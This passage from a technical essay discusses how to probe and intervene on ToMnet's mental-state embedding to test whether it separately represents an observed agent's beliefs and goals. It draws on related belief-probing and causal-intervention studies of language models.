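Situations that reveal the differences must also be common enough in the data. Suppose half the agents in a population are the first café agent and half are the second, and that past episodes show which type each agent is. In a fraction $q$ of the observer's queries, the agent has seen that A is open and the alternative is worth 2.5. An observer that merges the two types can do no better than predict 50–50 in those cases, which adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to its loss each time, and it loses nothing in the others. Distinguishing the types therefore lowers its average action loss by $q \ln 2$. Under ToMnet's information bottleneck, with $\beta = 0.01$, storing the type adds $0.01 \ln 2$ to the loss. Storing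 it therefore lowers the total loss only if such situations make up more than 1% of the queries.

Doering and colleagues studied simulated pedestrians whose destinations depend on their preferences among 24 places and their beliefs about which are open. Without its belief channel, the network's accuracy at predicting destinations stayed within one percentage point of the full model's, but removing the preference channel made it substantially worse. One likely reason is that the pedestrians' beliefs stay fixed during an episode. They never discover that a place they thought was closed is open, so in the data that place looks much like one they don't care for.

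A network trained on an ideal population would still not have to store beliefs and preferences separately. To predict the next move in the swap table, the observer needs only the agent's destination, left or right. ToMnet's other losses require more information. An agent that wants green will consume it on the left, while one that wants blue will find the wrong object there and start searching, so the observer has to distinguish the two to predict what each will consume. But it could do so with four unrelated activation patterns, one for each cell of the table, instead of one feature for the belief and another for the preference. The predictions of the two schemes might differ only on a combination missing from training, where separate features would make it easier to get the right answer.

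Research on *disentangled* representations, in which each underlying factor has its own part of the code, has run into the same problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that no method can find such a code from unlabelled data alone, without assumptions about both the model and the data. The idea is easiest to see with two independent, normally distributed factors $z_1$ and $z_2$. The mixtures

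$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

are also independent and have the same distribution. A model built on the mixtures can generate exactly the same data as one built on the original factors. The theorem extends this to any set of factors that vary independently and have a probability density, so independence alone isn't enough to pick out the right ones.

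They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods meant to encourage disentanglement. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. These networks learned to compress and reconstruct images, whereas ToMnet predicts actions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But ToMnet's loss doesn't depend on the format of its embedding either, because the prediction net can undo any reversible scrambling.

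Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of disentanglement in practice, since a network's design or the structure of its data can favour one code over another. ToMnet's design has one such bias, because it summarises past episodes separately from the current one. This helps to separate what an agent generally wants from what it currently believes, but not its current belief from its current goal, because both can change within an episode and the mental-state embedding can encode both.

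## Reading beliefs and goals out of the embedding

Training on behaviour doesn't force ToMnet to represent beliefs and goals separately, so checking whether it does requires examining the embedding. The usual tool is a probe, which learns to predict a labelled quantity from a network's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. A *linear* probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, so it can find information that the network has already put into a simple form but can compute very little else. If it succeeds, the network is therefore more likely than the probe to have computed the information.

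No published study appears to have probed ToMnet's $e_{\text{mental}}$, although the original paper describes nearly everything such a study would need. Work on related networks has mostly looked at outputs. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2025) trained small transformers on Sally-Anne questions about one character's belief, then measured how accurately they answered questions about nested beliefs. A case study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) concludes that a ToMnet variant, ToMnet-N, succeeds mainly by recognizing patterns, not by inferring mental states. A probe would test that conclusion fairly directly.

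### A probe for the mental-state embedding

Labels for beliefs already exist, because the observed agents in Rabinowitz and colleagues' later experiments output a distribution $b_k$ for each object $k$. The most general linear probe would connect all 3,872 numbers in the embedding to all 122 possibilities (the 121 squares and "absent"). It would have 472,506 parameters per object, enough to memorise a lot of training data.

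A much smaller probe makes use of the embedding's layout as a map. Let $E_s$ be the 32 numbers at square $s$ and $\bar E$ their average over the whole maze. The probe applies the same weights $w_k$ at every square:

$$\hat b_k(s) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot E_s + c_k)}{Z_k}, \qquad \hat b_k(\text{absent}) = \frac{\exp(v_k \cdot \bar E + d_k)}{Z_k},$$

where $Z_k$ makes the 122 probabilities sum to one. This probe has only 66 parameters per object. It assumes that information about a square is stored at that square, which is plausible because the mental-state net consists of convolutional layers, which process each square together with its neighbours. If the large probe succeeded and the small one failed, either the network stores beliefs in some other arrangement or the large probe is overfitting.

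Training the probe minimises $-\sum_s b_k(s)\log \hat b_k(s)$, the same loss used to train ToMnet's belief output, but the probe's gradients must not update ToMnet. The embedding covers the agent's behaviour only up to the step before the query, so the matching label is the agent's belief at step $t-1$.

The goal probe is simpler. It takes the same tensor and outputs a probability for each of the five objects the agent might be pursuing:

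$$\hat g = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{vec}(E) + u\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}(E)$ is the tensor flattened into one long list, and $U$ and $u$ are the probe's weights. The label should be the object the agent is pursuing, not the one it ends up consuming. For sighted agents with memory, this label is easy to get from the agents' rewards. It is the subgoal until the agent reaches the subgoal, and the preferred object afterwards.

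Once an agent has passed the subgoal, however, its goal is the same as its preference, which the character embedding already encodes. A probe that decodes "blue" from $e_{\text{mental}}$ at that point might have found either the goal or the preference. To separate them, researchers would need agents whose goals change while their preferences stay the same. The planners with high movement costs behaved this way, but the ToMnet that observed them had no mental-state net.

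Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare the two probes, because one chooses among 122 possibilities and the other among five. *CoSToM* (2026), a study of language models, reports that intentions were much harder to decode than beliefs or desires. Accuracy was about 15% for intentions, while accuracy for desires peaked at about 37% in a negotiation task. It attributes the gap to the greater complexity of intentions, but a gap in raw accuracy can also come from the number of possible answers and how evenly they occur. A better measure is the share of a control's error that the probe removes:

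$$G = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(b \,\|\, \hat b_{\text{probe}})\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(b \,\|\, \hat b_{\text{control}})\big]}.$$

$G$ is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than the control. The same formula works for goals.

### Why most trials are useless

An agent that has seen the blue object is nearly always right about where it is. Swaps happen on 10% of visits to the subgoal, and each swap randomly rearranges four objects, which leaves the blue one in place a quarter of the time. The blue object therefore moves on only 7.5% of visits, and the agent sees some of those moves. A probe that decoded only the current layout of the maze would match the agent's best guess at least 92.5% of the time.

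The informative trials are the ones where the object has moved and the agent doesn't know. Researchers control the simulator, so they can produce as many of these trials as they like by forcing a swap in every test episode. They have to take the measurement at least one step after the swap, when the mental-state net has processed the new layout, and before the agent discovers the change.

False-belief trials also have to be common in the probe's training data. In ordinary episodes, the current layout predicts the labels very well, so a probe trained on those episodes might rely on the layout even if the embedding also contained the agent's beliefs. It would then fail the false-belief test because of its training data rather than any failing in ToMnet.

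These trials rule out the possibility that the embedding is a record of the current layout, but it could still be a record of the old one. To rule that out, researchers need to use objects the agent has never seen.

A linear probe is well suited to this test. Suppose the embedding stored two separate maps, one of where the object was, $L(s)$, and one of which squares the agent had seen, $V(s)$, each with values of 0 or 1. The probe would then score each square by

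$$aL(s) + vV(s) + c.$$

When the agent has never seen the object, the object's square should score the same as every other unseen square, so $a$ must be zero. But when the agent has seen the object, its square should score far above the other seen squares, so $a$ must be large. No choice of weights meets both conditions. The larger probe has the same problem because it also adds the contributions of the two maps. A linear probe can therefore be right about both seen and unseen objects only if the network has already combined where things were with what the agent saw.

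A registration of the object together with the map of seen squares would be enough for this, so researchers would still need to test the network on partly seen swaps to show that it represents a belief.

The easiest ToMnet to start with is the one trained only on agents with a 5 × 5 window, because its mental-state net can treat the window size as fixed.

### Controls

Even on the right trials, a probe can score well for uninteresting reasons. Running the same probe on other inputs helps to identify them:

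| Probe's input or labels | What it would mean if this did as well as $e_{\text{mental}}$ with the real labels |
|---|---|
| Query state | The label follows from the current layout |
| Raw record of the current episode | The mental-state net has not made the information easier to read |
| Character embedding | The label reflects a stable trait of the agent |
| Embedding from an untrained network | The architecture preserves the information without any learning |
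| Random labels | The probe is memorising its training examples |

Each step of the raw record has twelve maps of 121 squares, so 50 steps come to 72,600 numbers, nearly nineteen times as many as in the embedding. A probe on all of them could do badly just by overfitting, which would make the embedding look better than it is. The small probe gives a fairer comparison because it shares its weights across squares.

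An untrained network is a strong baseline for probing. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes past inputs into its present state, and a linear probe may be able to recover an object's old position from that state. The relevant measure is how much training improves the probe's accuracy over this baseline.

The random-label control comes from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who developed it in 2019 for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word an arbitrary tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which, so its accuracy on them measures its capacity to memorise. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the random one *selectivity*. For ToMnet, each maze could be labelled with a random square, and the probe could be tested on other steps from the same mazes. Just renumbering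 the 122 possibilities wouldn't work, because the large probe could learn the new numbers as easily as the original ones.

The final scores should come from mazes and agents that were not used to develop the probe. Rabinowitz and colleagues made four agents from each trained network by permuting the colours in its input, so that an agent that preferred blue became one that preferred pink. Because the four copies have the same quirks of movement, they all have to go on the same side of the training-test split, as they did when the researchers divided the agents for ToMnet itself.

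It would also help to test the probe on layers that must contain information about beliefs, such as the shared layers of the prediction net in the ToMnet with a trained belief output. If the probe can't find the information there, its failure on $e_{\text{mental}}$ is little evidence that the embedding lacks it.

If the probe beat every control on false beliefs and unseen objects in a ToMnet trained only on behaviour, that would be good evidence that the mental-state net computes something close to the agent's beliefs and stores it in a form that later layers could extract with a weighted sum. Showing that those layers do use it would take an intervention. Success on the preferred object alone would be weaker evidence, because the believed position of that object is also the agent's destination.

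A failed probe would be harder to interpret. The embedding might hold beliefs in a nonlinear form, which would not hurt ToMnet's predictions because its prediction net is deep enough to decode them. Researchers could narrow this down by running the probe on each layer of the prediction net. If beliefs became readable there but not in $e_{\text{mental}}$, the most likely explanation would be that the embedding holds a record of the episode and the prediction net computes the belief from it.

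### Decoding where other agents will end up

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment of this kind on a different network. Three agents moved around a flat area with three landmarks and were rewarded for covering all three without colliding. Each agent received its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and other agents. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory.

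After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes and fitted linear readouts to predict which landmark each agent would be covering at the last step. They fitted a separate readout for each of the 25 time steps and held back a quarter of the episodes for testing. Readouts from an agent's first hidden layer predicted the other agents' final landmarks with 50–70% accuracy, where chance was 33%. Readouts from the second hidden layer and from the network's inputs were less accurate, and those from its actions were close to chance.

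The comparison with the inputs is the most useful because the hidden layers receive only those inputs and so can't contain information that the inputs lack. The first layer must therefore have made the information easier to read. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the second layer is more involved in choosing the agent's own action and loses some of the first layer's information about the other agents.

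The experiment also shows how unbalanced labels can inflate a result. Under the standard training method, the agents developed favourite landmarks. In one run, among episodes in which each agent covered a different landmark, agent 3 went to landmark 3 in 99%, and the other two agents each went to their favourite in about 75%. A readout could therefore do very well by always guessing each agent's favourite. To avoid this, the researchers took their main results from agents trained with their order shuffled in every episode, which evened out how often each agent covered each landmark.

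Having favourite landmarks also hurt the agents' performance. When the researchers paired agent 1 from that run with two new agents that always went to fixed landmarks and left only landmark 3 free, the team covered all three landmarks in just 3% of episodes. Agent 1 had adapted to its original partners' fixed habits and couldn't adjust to the new agents' behaviour.

Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents model one another's intentions. But their label is an outcome, which can be predicted without attributing a goal, just as someone who knows the slope of a lawn can predict where a ball will stop rolling.

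The readouts were above chance at the first step, before the other agents had acted, so they must have relied on the starting arrangement, perhaps on which agent was nearest to which landmark. Nearness is a nonlinear function of the coordinates, so readouts from a hidden layer that computed it would be more accurate than readouts from the raw inputs. An agent needs the same distances to choose its own landmark.

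The agent's own target could also explain some of the result. If the three agents cover three different landmarks, the other two must end up at the landmarks the agent isn't heading for. Its own target would therefore be enough to predict another agent's with 50% accuracy. Matiisen and colleagues report no control for this. An easy one would be to test the readout separately for each landmark where the agent itself ended up.

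The same ambiguity would affect ToMnet, which is explicitly trained to predict which objects the agent will consume. Tests of a goal probe should therefore include trials in which the goal and the outcome differ. ToMnet's random walls create some of these trials, because they occasionally trap an agent so that it can't reach any object before time runs out. If an agent is seeking the blue object and hasn't discovered that it is sealed off, the agent's goal is still the blue object, but the correct forecast is that the agent won't consume it. A probe trained on ordinary episodes that still output "blue" in this case would be decoding something more like a goal than a forecast.

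*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) used a better label, the hidden subgoals that had actually governed the agents' behaviour. It trained a six-layer transformer to predict sequences of behaviour in a gridworld, froze it, and fitted linear probes for these subgoals. Probe accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. The setup is close to ToMnet's, since both networks learn to predict behaviour without receiving the labels. The probes did worse on versions of the network trained for more than 100,000 steps, so more training at prediction doesn't always make goals easier to read.

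The word "goal" can be misleading in this literature. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a grid square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, using the square's coordinates and the activations of a language model navigating the grid. Like the small probe for $e_{\text{mental}}$, it used the same weights for every square. But "goal" there means a marked square on the model's own map, so decoding its position shows that the model represents where the square is, which is a belief about the world.

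### Belief probes in language models

Researchers have done more work on decoding other characters' beliefs from language models. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories, each followed by a statement of a possible belief. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor either watches or doesn't. The statement is that the pitcher contains either almond milk or oat milk, depending on the version. The researchers labelled each statement by whether it is true, which they call the *oracle's* belief, and by whether Noor would think it true.

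A separate linear probe was trained on each of the model's attention heads (the components that move information between words). The probes on many heads were accurate about the oracle. Most were no better than guessing about the protagonist, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

The design makes that second result more impressive. Noor accepts the statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. Neither the statement's truth nor whether she saw the swap predicts her answer alone, and no weighted sum of the two does either. Two separate maps would create the same obstacle in ToMnet's embedding. If a linear probe can read Noor's belief from a set of heads, those heads must contain some combination of the two facts.

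Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) extended this to twelve models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*. They probed the *residual stream*, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Probe accuracy for the oracle's beliefs was close to 100% in nearly all models and 95% even in the smallest. For the protagonist's beliefs, it was about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B, and it rose with model size. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions or chat changed accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

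On Zhu and colleagues' balanced stories, a probe that detects only the truth scores 50% on the protagonist's beliefs. If the protagonist had usually been right, the same probe would have scored higher, which would have hidden the gap between oracle and protagonist.

Bortoletto and colleagues also checked whether their probes were memorising. The largest had 16,385 parameters, so they compressed the activations to between 2 and 1,000 dimensions and trained new probes on them. The new probes generally recovered most of the accuracy with less than a tenth of the original dimensions, and the researchers found no strong evidence of memorisation.

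However, the probes' accuracy on the protagonist's belief was easy to disrupt. Adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered it, and so did adding an irrelevant second statement. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story should have helped, but it generally lowered accuracy too. Accuracy on the oracle's belief barely changed. If the models have a representation of the protagonist's belief, it is much less stable than their representation of the facts. A similar test for ToMnet would add a detour or a distant wall that leaves the agent's belief unchanged, and check whether the decoded belief also stays the same.

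*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) ran a version of this experiment with multimodal models, showing them videos of an agent in a two-dimensional gridworld and fitting probes for both labels. Many attention heads supported accurate answers about the protagonist, whereas Zhu and colleagues found only a few that did with text. The paper suggests that the simplicity of the grid helps. Unlike ToMnet, which sees only movements, these models had learned from large amounts of human text, in which people often describe what others think.

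A probe can also decode the content of a belief without detecting anything that marks it as a belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" followed by the fact that it is really red. They conclude from interventions that the models keep the believed colour in a slot that works the same way for beliefs and facts. A separate mechanism, active where the question is asked, selects whether to report the believed or the real colour. A probe on the slot would return "blue" and might be mistaken for a belief detector. ToMnet would work similarly if $e_{\text{mental}}$ held only a stored map.

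Researchers can test for this by including cases that have the same structure but involve no belief. For language models, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* used outdated photographs and copied variables in Python code. For ToMnet, researchers could use the blind agents. A blind agent that walks past the blue object doesn't know it is there, so if a belief probe still marked the object's old square, it would be detecting the maze's layout rather than the agent's belief.

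### The geometry of belief states

These probes all test for labels that the researchers chose. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead started from a theory of what a good predictor has to represent, then looked for that representation in the model.

They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal observer who knows the rules can't see the state but can keep a probability for each possibility. If $\eta$ is the list of these probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ contains the chances of moving between each pair of states while emitting symbol $x$, then seeing $x$ changes the list to

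$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the entries, so that the new probabilities sum to one. Shai and colleagues call $\eta$ a *belief state*. The belief here belongs to the observer and concerns the source of the data. It isn't a belief that the observer attributes to someone else.

For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear regression from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced the fractal closely. The regression was fitted on 20% of the inputs and held for the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually as the transformer trained. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs made the regression map everything to the centre of the triangle, which shows that a linear fit can't produce the fractal when the residual stream and the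 belief states are unrelated.

A second process, with 36 belief states, tested whether the network stores more than its next prediction requires. Many of these states imply the same probabilities for the next symbol, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its internal states closely followed the distances between the ideal belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) and only weakly followed the differences in next-symbol probabilities ($R^2 = 0.31$). The regression worked only on all the layers together, not on any single layer, so a probe on one part of ToMnet could also miss information.

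There is a mathematical reason to expect linear structure. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), on transformers trained on games of chance, points out that the probability of the next observation is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief state. A network that stores the belief state linearly can therefore compute its prediction with one weighted sum. Linear storage is convenient but not necessary. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. The argument is weaker for ToMnet, which has several nonlinear layers between the embedding and the predictions.

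Shai and colleagues didn't test whether their networks carry out the updating, but *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later described an attention-based algorithm for a constrained form of it. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid an eight-state variable in more realistic text and again recovered the ideal observer's probabilities, with some noise. A regression on a control model's activations also predicted the current state more often than chance, even though that model didn't represent those probabilities. This is a reason to score the ToMnet probe on the whole 122-way distribution, since a much cruder representation could be enough to predict the most likely square.

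Probe evaluations should also give some credit for near misses. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used a probe to decode a language-model agent's own position among 39 squares. Before the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's prediction was exactly right only 34.8% of the time, against 2.56% by chance, but it was within one step of the right square 95.5% of the time.

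If ToMnet behaved like these transformers, $e_{\text{mental}}$ would hold the observer's probabilities for the hidden causes of the agent's behaviour, including the agent's beliefs and goals. The embedding has only 3,872 numbers, so it couldn't hold a probability for each of the more than 200 million ways to place four objects on 121 squares. It would have to compress them, for example by keeping a separate distribution for each object, which would take fewer than 500 numbers.

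The network might still represent preference and belief as one joint distribution, with no separate variable for either, and both probes would succeed. The probability that an agent wants blue is the sum of the probabilities of every combination of preference and belief in which it wants blue, and the probability of each belief is a similar sum. Each probe could therefore compute its answer as a weighted sum of the joint probabilities.

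A third probe, for the combination of goal and belief, could tell the difference. Suppose again that a swap has moved the blue object from left to right and the green one from right to left, and that the observer doesn't know which object the agent wants or whether it saw the swap. If all four combinations are equally likely beforehand, then after a step in either direction there is a 50% chance that the agent wants blue and a 50% chance that it missed the swap. But the chance that both are true is 50% after a step to the left and zero after a step to the right. An embedding that stored only the two separate probabilities would be the same in both cases, so the third probe would fail.

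## Changing the embedding to see what the network uses

A probe can decode information from $e_{\text{mental}}$ that has no effect on ToMnet's predictions. The prediction net starts by taking weighted sums of the numbers at each square and its neighbours. Let $E_s$ be the embedding's 32 numbers at square $s$, and $W$ the weights that multiply them. If some direction $u$ in this 32-dimensional space satisfies $Wu = 0$, then

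$$W(E_s + c\,u) = W E_s$$

for every amount $c$. The embedding could hold the agent's belief about the blue object along $u$, and a linear probe could read it perfectly, but the predictions would be the same without it. If the weights were tiny instead of zero, the result would be much the same.

Training may leave information in the embedding that the prediction net doesn't use, because ToMnet's ordinary losses don't penalize extra information. A recurrent network also carries traces of its past inputs forward even before training. Finding out what the prediction net uses therefore requires an *intervention*, in which researchers change the embedding and see how the predictions change.

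### From replacing everything to swapping a subspace

The crudest intervention replaces the whole embedding, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did when they shuffled embeddings between samples. Setting the embedding to zero isn't a neutral alternative, because ToMnet gets an all-zero embedding at the start of every episode. Zeros in the middle of an episode would make the prediction net respond as if the agent had only just started.

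A more selective intervention erases one decoded direction. If $u$ is the direction that a linear probe found, scaled to length one, the edit at every square is

$$E'_s = E_s - (u \cdot E_s)\,u.$$

If erasing $u$ harms the predictions more than erasing a random direction does, the prediction net was using something that lies along $u$. The result doesn't show what that information represents. It could be the agent's destination, which often coincides with the believed position of the object it wants. The erasure might also be incomplete, which would be the case if a fresh probe could still find the belief in the remaining 31 dimensions.

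An *interchange intervention* is more informative because it sets the activations to a specific value. Researchers run the network on two inputs, a base and a donor, and replace some activations in the base run with those from the donor run. If these activations encode where the agent thinks the blue object is, the network should predict what the base agent would do if it had the donor agent's belief.

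Copying all 32 numbers at a square also copies everything else they encode. A *subspace swap* copies only part of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to find the right part, called distributed alignment search. For an activation vector $h$, the swap is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{donor}}\big].$$

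$R$ is a rotation, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that selects which rotated coordinates to copy. Multiplying by $R^{\top}$ rotates the result back. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form, in which any learnable invertible function can replace $R$.

To find $R$, researchers write down a simple algorithm that might explain the network, with named variables such as "believed position of the blue object". They work out what the algorithm would output if one variable took its value from the donor. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$, with the network's weights fixed, until the swap makes the network give that output as often as possible. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn $m$ as well, so researchers don't have to guess how many dimensions the variable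 occupies.

The usual score is *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm give the same output after corresponding edits. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both.

A representation can get a perfect score and still be mislabeled. In one of its two experiments, *Finding Alignments* reports a perfect match for a variable that seemed to encode whether one word entails another. Closer inspection showed that the representation broke down into parts that encoded the identities of the words. A "belief" component in ToMnet might similarly break down into an old map and a record of which squares the agent has seen.

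### A proposed test with two episodes

The following is a proposed test that no published study appears to have run on ToMnet. It uses an agent that prefers blue and has a 5 × 5 window. The agent walks past one place on the left of the maze and another on the right, then enters a short dead end that contains the subgoal. In the base episode, the blue object is on the left and the green one is on the right. In the donor episode, they are the other way round.

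When the agent steps on the subgoal, a swap event rearranges the objects without the agent seeing it. The researchers choose the rearrangement so that both episodes end with the same layout: pink on the left, orange on the right, and blue and green in two far corners. The agent then steps out of the dead end into the query state, a junction where it can turn left or right but can't see either place.

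The route, the actions, $e_{\text{char}}$ and the query state are the same in both episodes. The episodes differ in where the agent saw the blue and green objects, which have to trade places because a swap event only moves objects among the squares they already occupy. The mental-state net has received one step of the new layout as input, so a record of the current layout would also be the same in both episodes.

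Without any edit, ToMnet should predict left in the base episode and right in the donor. If it does, copying the whole of $e_{\text{mental}}$ must turn left into right, since no other input to the prediction net differs. The researchers then copy only the component they suspect of encoding the agent's beliefs about the two objects. The result depends on what the component really encodes, and further donors help to separate the possibilities:

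| What the copied component encodes | Donor saw blue on the right | Donor is pursuing green | Donor hasn't reached the subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Turns right | Turns left | Turns left |
| Current goal | Turns left | Turns right | Goes back into the dead end |
| Plan stage | Turns left | Turns left | Goes back into the dead end |

Apart from the difference in the heading, each donor matches the base episode as closely as possible. "Turns left" is the original prediction, so it means the edit had no effect.

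The second donor is hard to produce in ToMnet's mazes. If an agent that prefers green took exactly the same route, a mental-state net that doesn't receive $e_{\text{char}}$ would give it the same embedding, so there would be no goal to copy. Even if there were one, $e_{\text{char}}$ would still indicate a preference for blue and might outweigh it. The three-room task that Nguyen and colleagues built for ToMMY suits this donor better, because the colour of a box that the agent finds during the episode determines which key it needs. Two episodes with different boxes then differ in the goal while the agent's character stays the same. The third donor has a similar difficulty, since the query state may already show that the subgoal is gone.

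An embedding that represented an old map of the maze, rather than the agent's belief, would also pass the test in the first column. To rule this out, the researchers need a donor episode in which the blue object was on the right but the agent never came close enough to see it. If the embedding represents a belief, copying it from this donor should make ToMnet predict a search, because the donor agent had no definite idea of where the blue object was. ToMnet should instead predict that the agent will turn right without searching if the embedding represents an old map.

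### Separating beliefs from goals in both directions

The next move alone can't show whether an edit changed a belief or a goal, because either change turns the base prediction from left to right. ToMnet's other outputs can distinguish the two edits:

| Edit to the base episode | Next move | Object the agent will eventually consume | Believed positions of blue and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: blue and green trade places | Left becomes right | Still blue | Trade places |
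| Goal: green instead of blue | Left becomes right | Becomes green | Stay the same |

The agent should still eventually consume blue after the belief edit, because it will notice that the object isn't where it expected and start to search. The last column requires the version of ToMnet with a belief output. For a ToMnet trained only on behaviour, a probe on the later layers of the prediction net could replace the belief output.

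Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. If researchers ran only the belief edit, the consumption output might barely change because it is hard to change with any edit. The goal edit rules this out, since it changes the consumption output but not the believed positions.

Editing a belief should also change the predictions for every goal that depends on that belief. Researchers could make the same edit but give the prediction net the character embedding of an agent that prefers green. The prediction should then change from right to left. For an agent that wants pink and has never seen it, the edit should make little difference unless it puts an unwanted object in the agent's way. If the edit changed the predictions only for agents that prefer blue, the edited component would represent something closer to a destination than to a belief.

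The goal edit needs to be tested across the same variety of episodes. It should send the agent to wherever it thinks green is, whether it saw green on the left or the right. A component that always produced "turn right" would represent a planned move rather than a goal.

### Editing one square at a time

Each square of the maze has its own 32 numbers in $e_{\text{mental}}$, so researchers can edit the embedding at one place and leave the rest alone. Let $P$ be the projection onto the belief subspace, which is $R^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(m)\,R$ in the earlier notation. For a chosen set of squares $S$, the edit is

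$$E'_s = \begin{cases} E_s + P\,(E_s^{\text{donor}} - E_s) & \text{if } s \in S,\\ E_s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Making 121 edits, each with a single square in $S$, produces a map of where the embedding affects the prediction. If ToMnet stores the agent's beliefs as a map, edits to the left-hand and right-hand places should have the largest effects. Two smaller edits are then possible. The first removes the blue object from the left without putting it anywhere else, and ToMnet should then predict that the agent will search. The second also writes the object into a third place, copied from an episode in which the agent saw it there, and ToMnet should then predict that the agent will go to that place.

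Information about a place won't be entirely confined to one square, because the mental-state net's convolutional layers can spread it to the surrounding squares. Researchers could therefore repeat the edits with blocks of 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 squares. If the prediction changed only when they copied the entire grid, the network would be storing the information in some form other than a local map.

A strong effect at the left-hand square could still come from the embedding marking the agent's destination rather than its belief, so researchers should also try an edit that moves pink, which the agent doesn't want. That edit should change where the agent believes pink is and little else.

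### Swapping what a story character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) ran detailed experiments of this kind on language models in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but the researchers also studied a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen model.

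They hypothesised that the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, it would first retrieve the label of the matching drink ("second") and then use that label to look up the word "coffee". They called each retrieval a *lookback*.

To test this, they took a donor story with the order reversed and new drinks, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the activations at the last token of the donor prompt into the original story. When they copied from layers after 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the activations held the word itself. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", the first drink in the original story, matching the donor's label of "first".

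This result is persuasive because "beer" isn't the right answer to the question in either story. The model would have output "tea" if the edit had only carried over the donor's answer, and "coffee" if the edit had done nothing.

The labels occupy few of the 8,192 dimensions in the model's activations at each token. In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues reproduced the two changes of answer by swapping subspaces of only 9 and 30 dimensions.

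The test on $e_{\text{mental}}$ could use the same method at a junction with three exits. In the base episode, the agent wants blue and saw it on the left. In the donor episode, the agent wants green, saw green on the right and saw blue at the top. ToMnet should predict left for the base episode and right for the donor. Copying only the belief about blue from the donor into the base episode should produce a third prediction, up.

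It is less clear how much the language-model results reveal about beliefs. In the basic stories, Carla believes the cup contains what she put in it, so the same retrieval would answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" The more relevant stories state whether one character can observe the other. Prakash and colleagues copied activations to change "cannot" to "can", and the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen. The model therefore uses information about who can see what, but the stories state this outright, while ToMnet has to infer it from how agents move.

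### Flipping beliefs in a wildfire model

Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, edited beliefs in a network that predicts how residents respond to wildfires. The network assigns a probability to each of six beliefs, such as "my home would be damaged" and "I might become injured". It learns these probabilities from what people did, without labels for what they believed. It uses them to predict a resident's immediate reaction (carry on as before, look for information, prepare and wait, or act at once) and whether the resident eventually evacuates.

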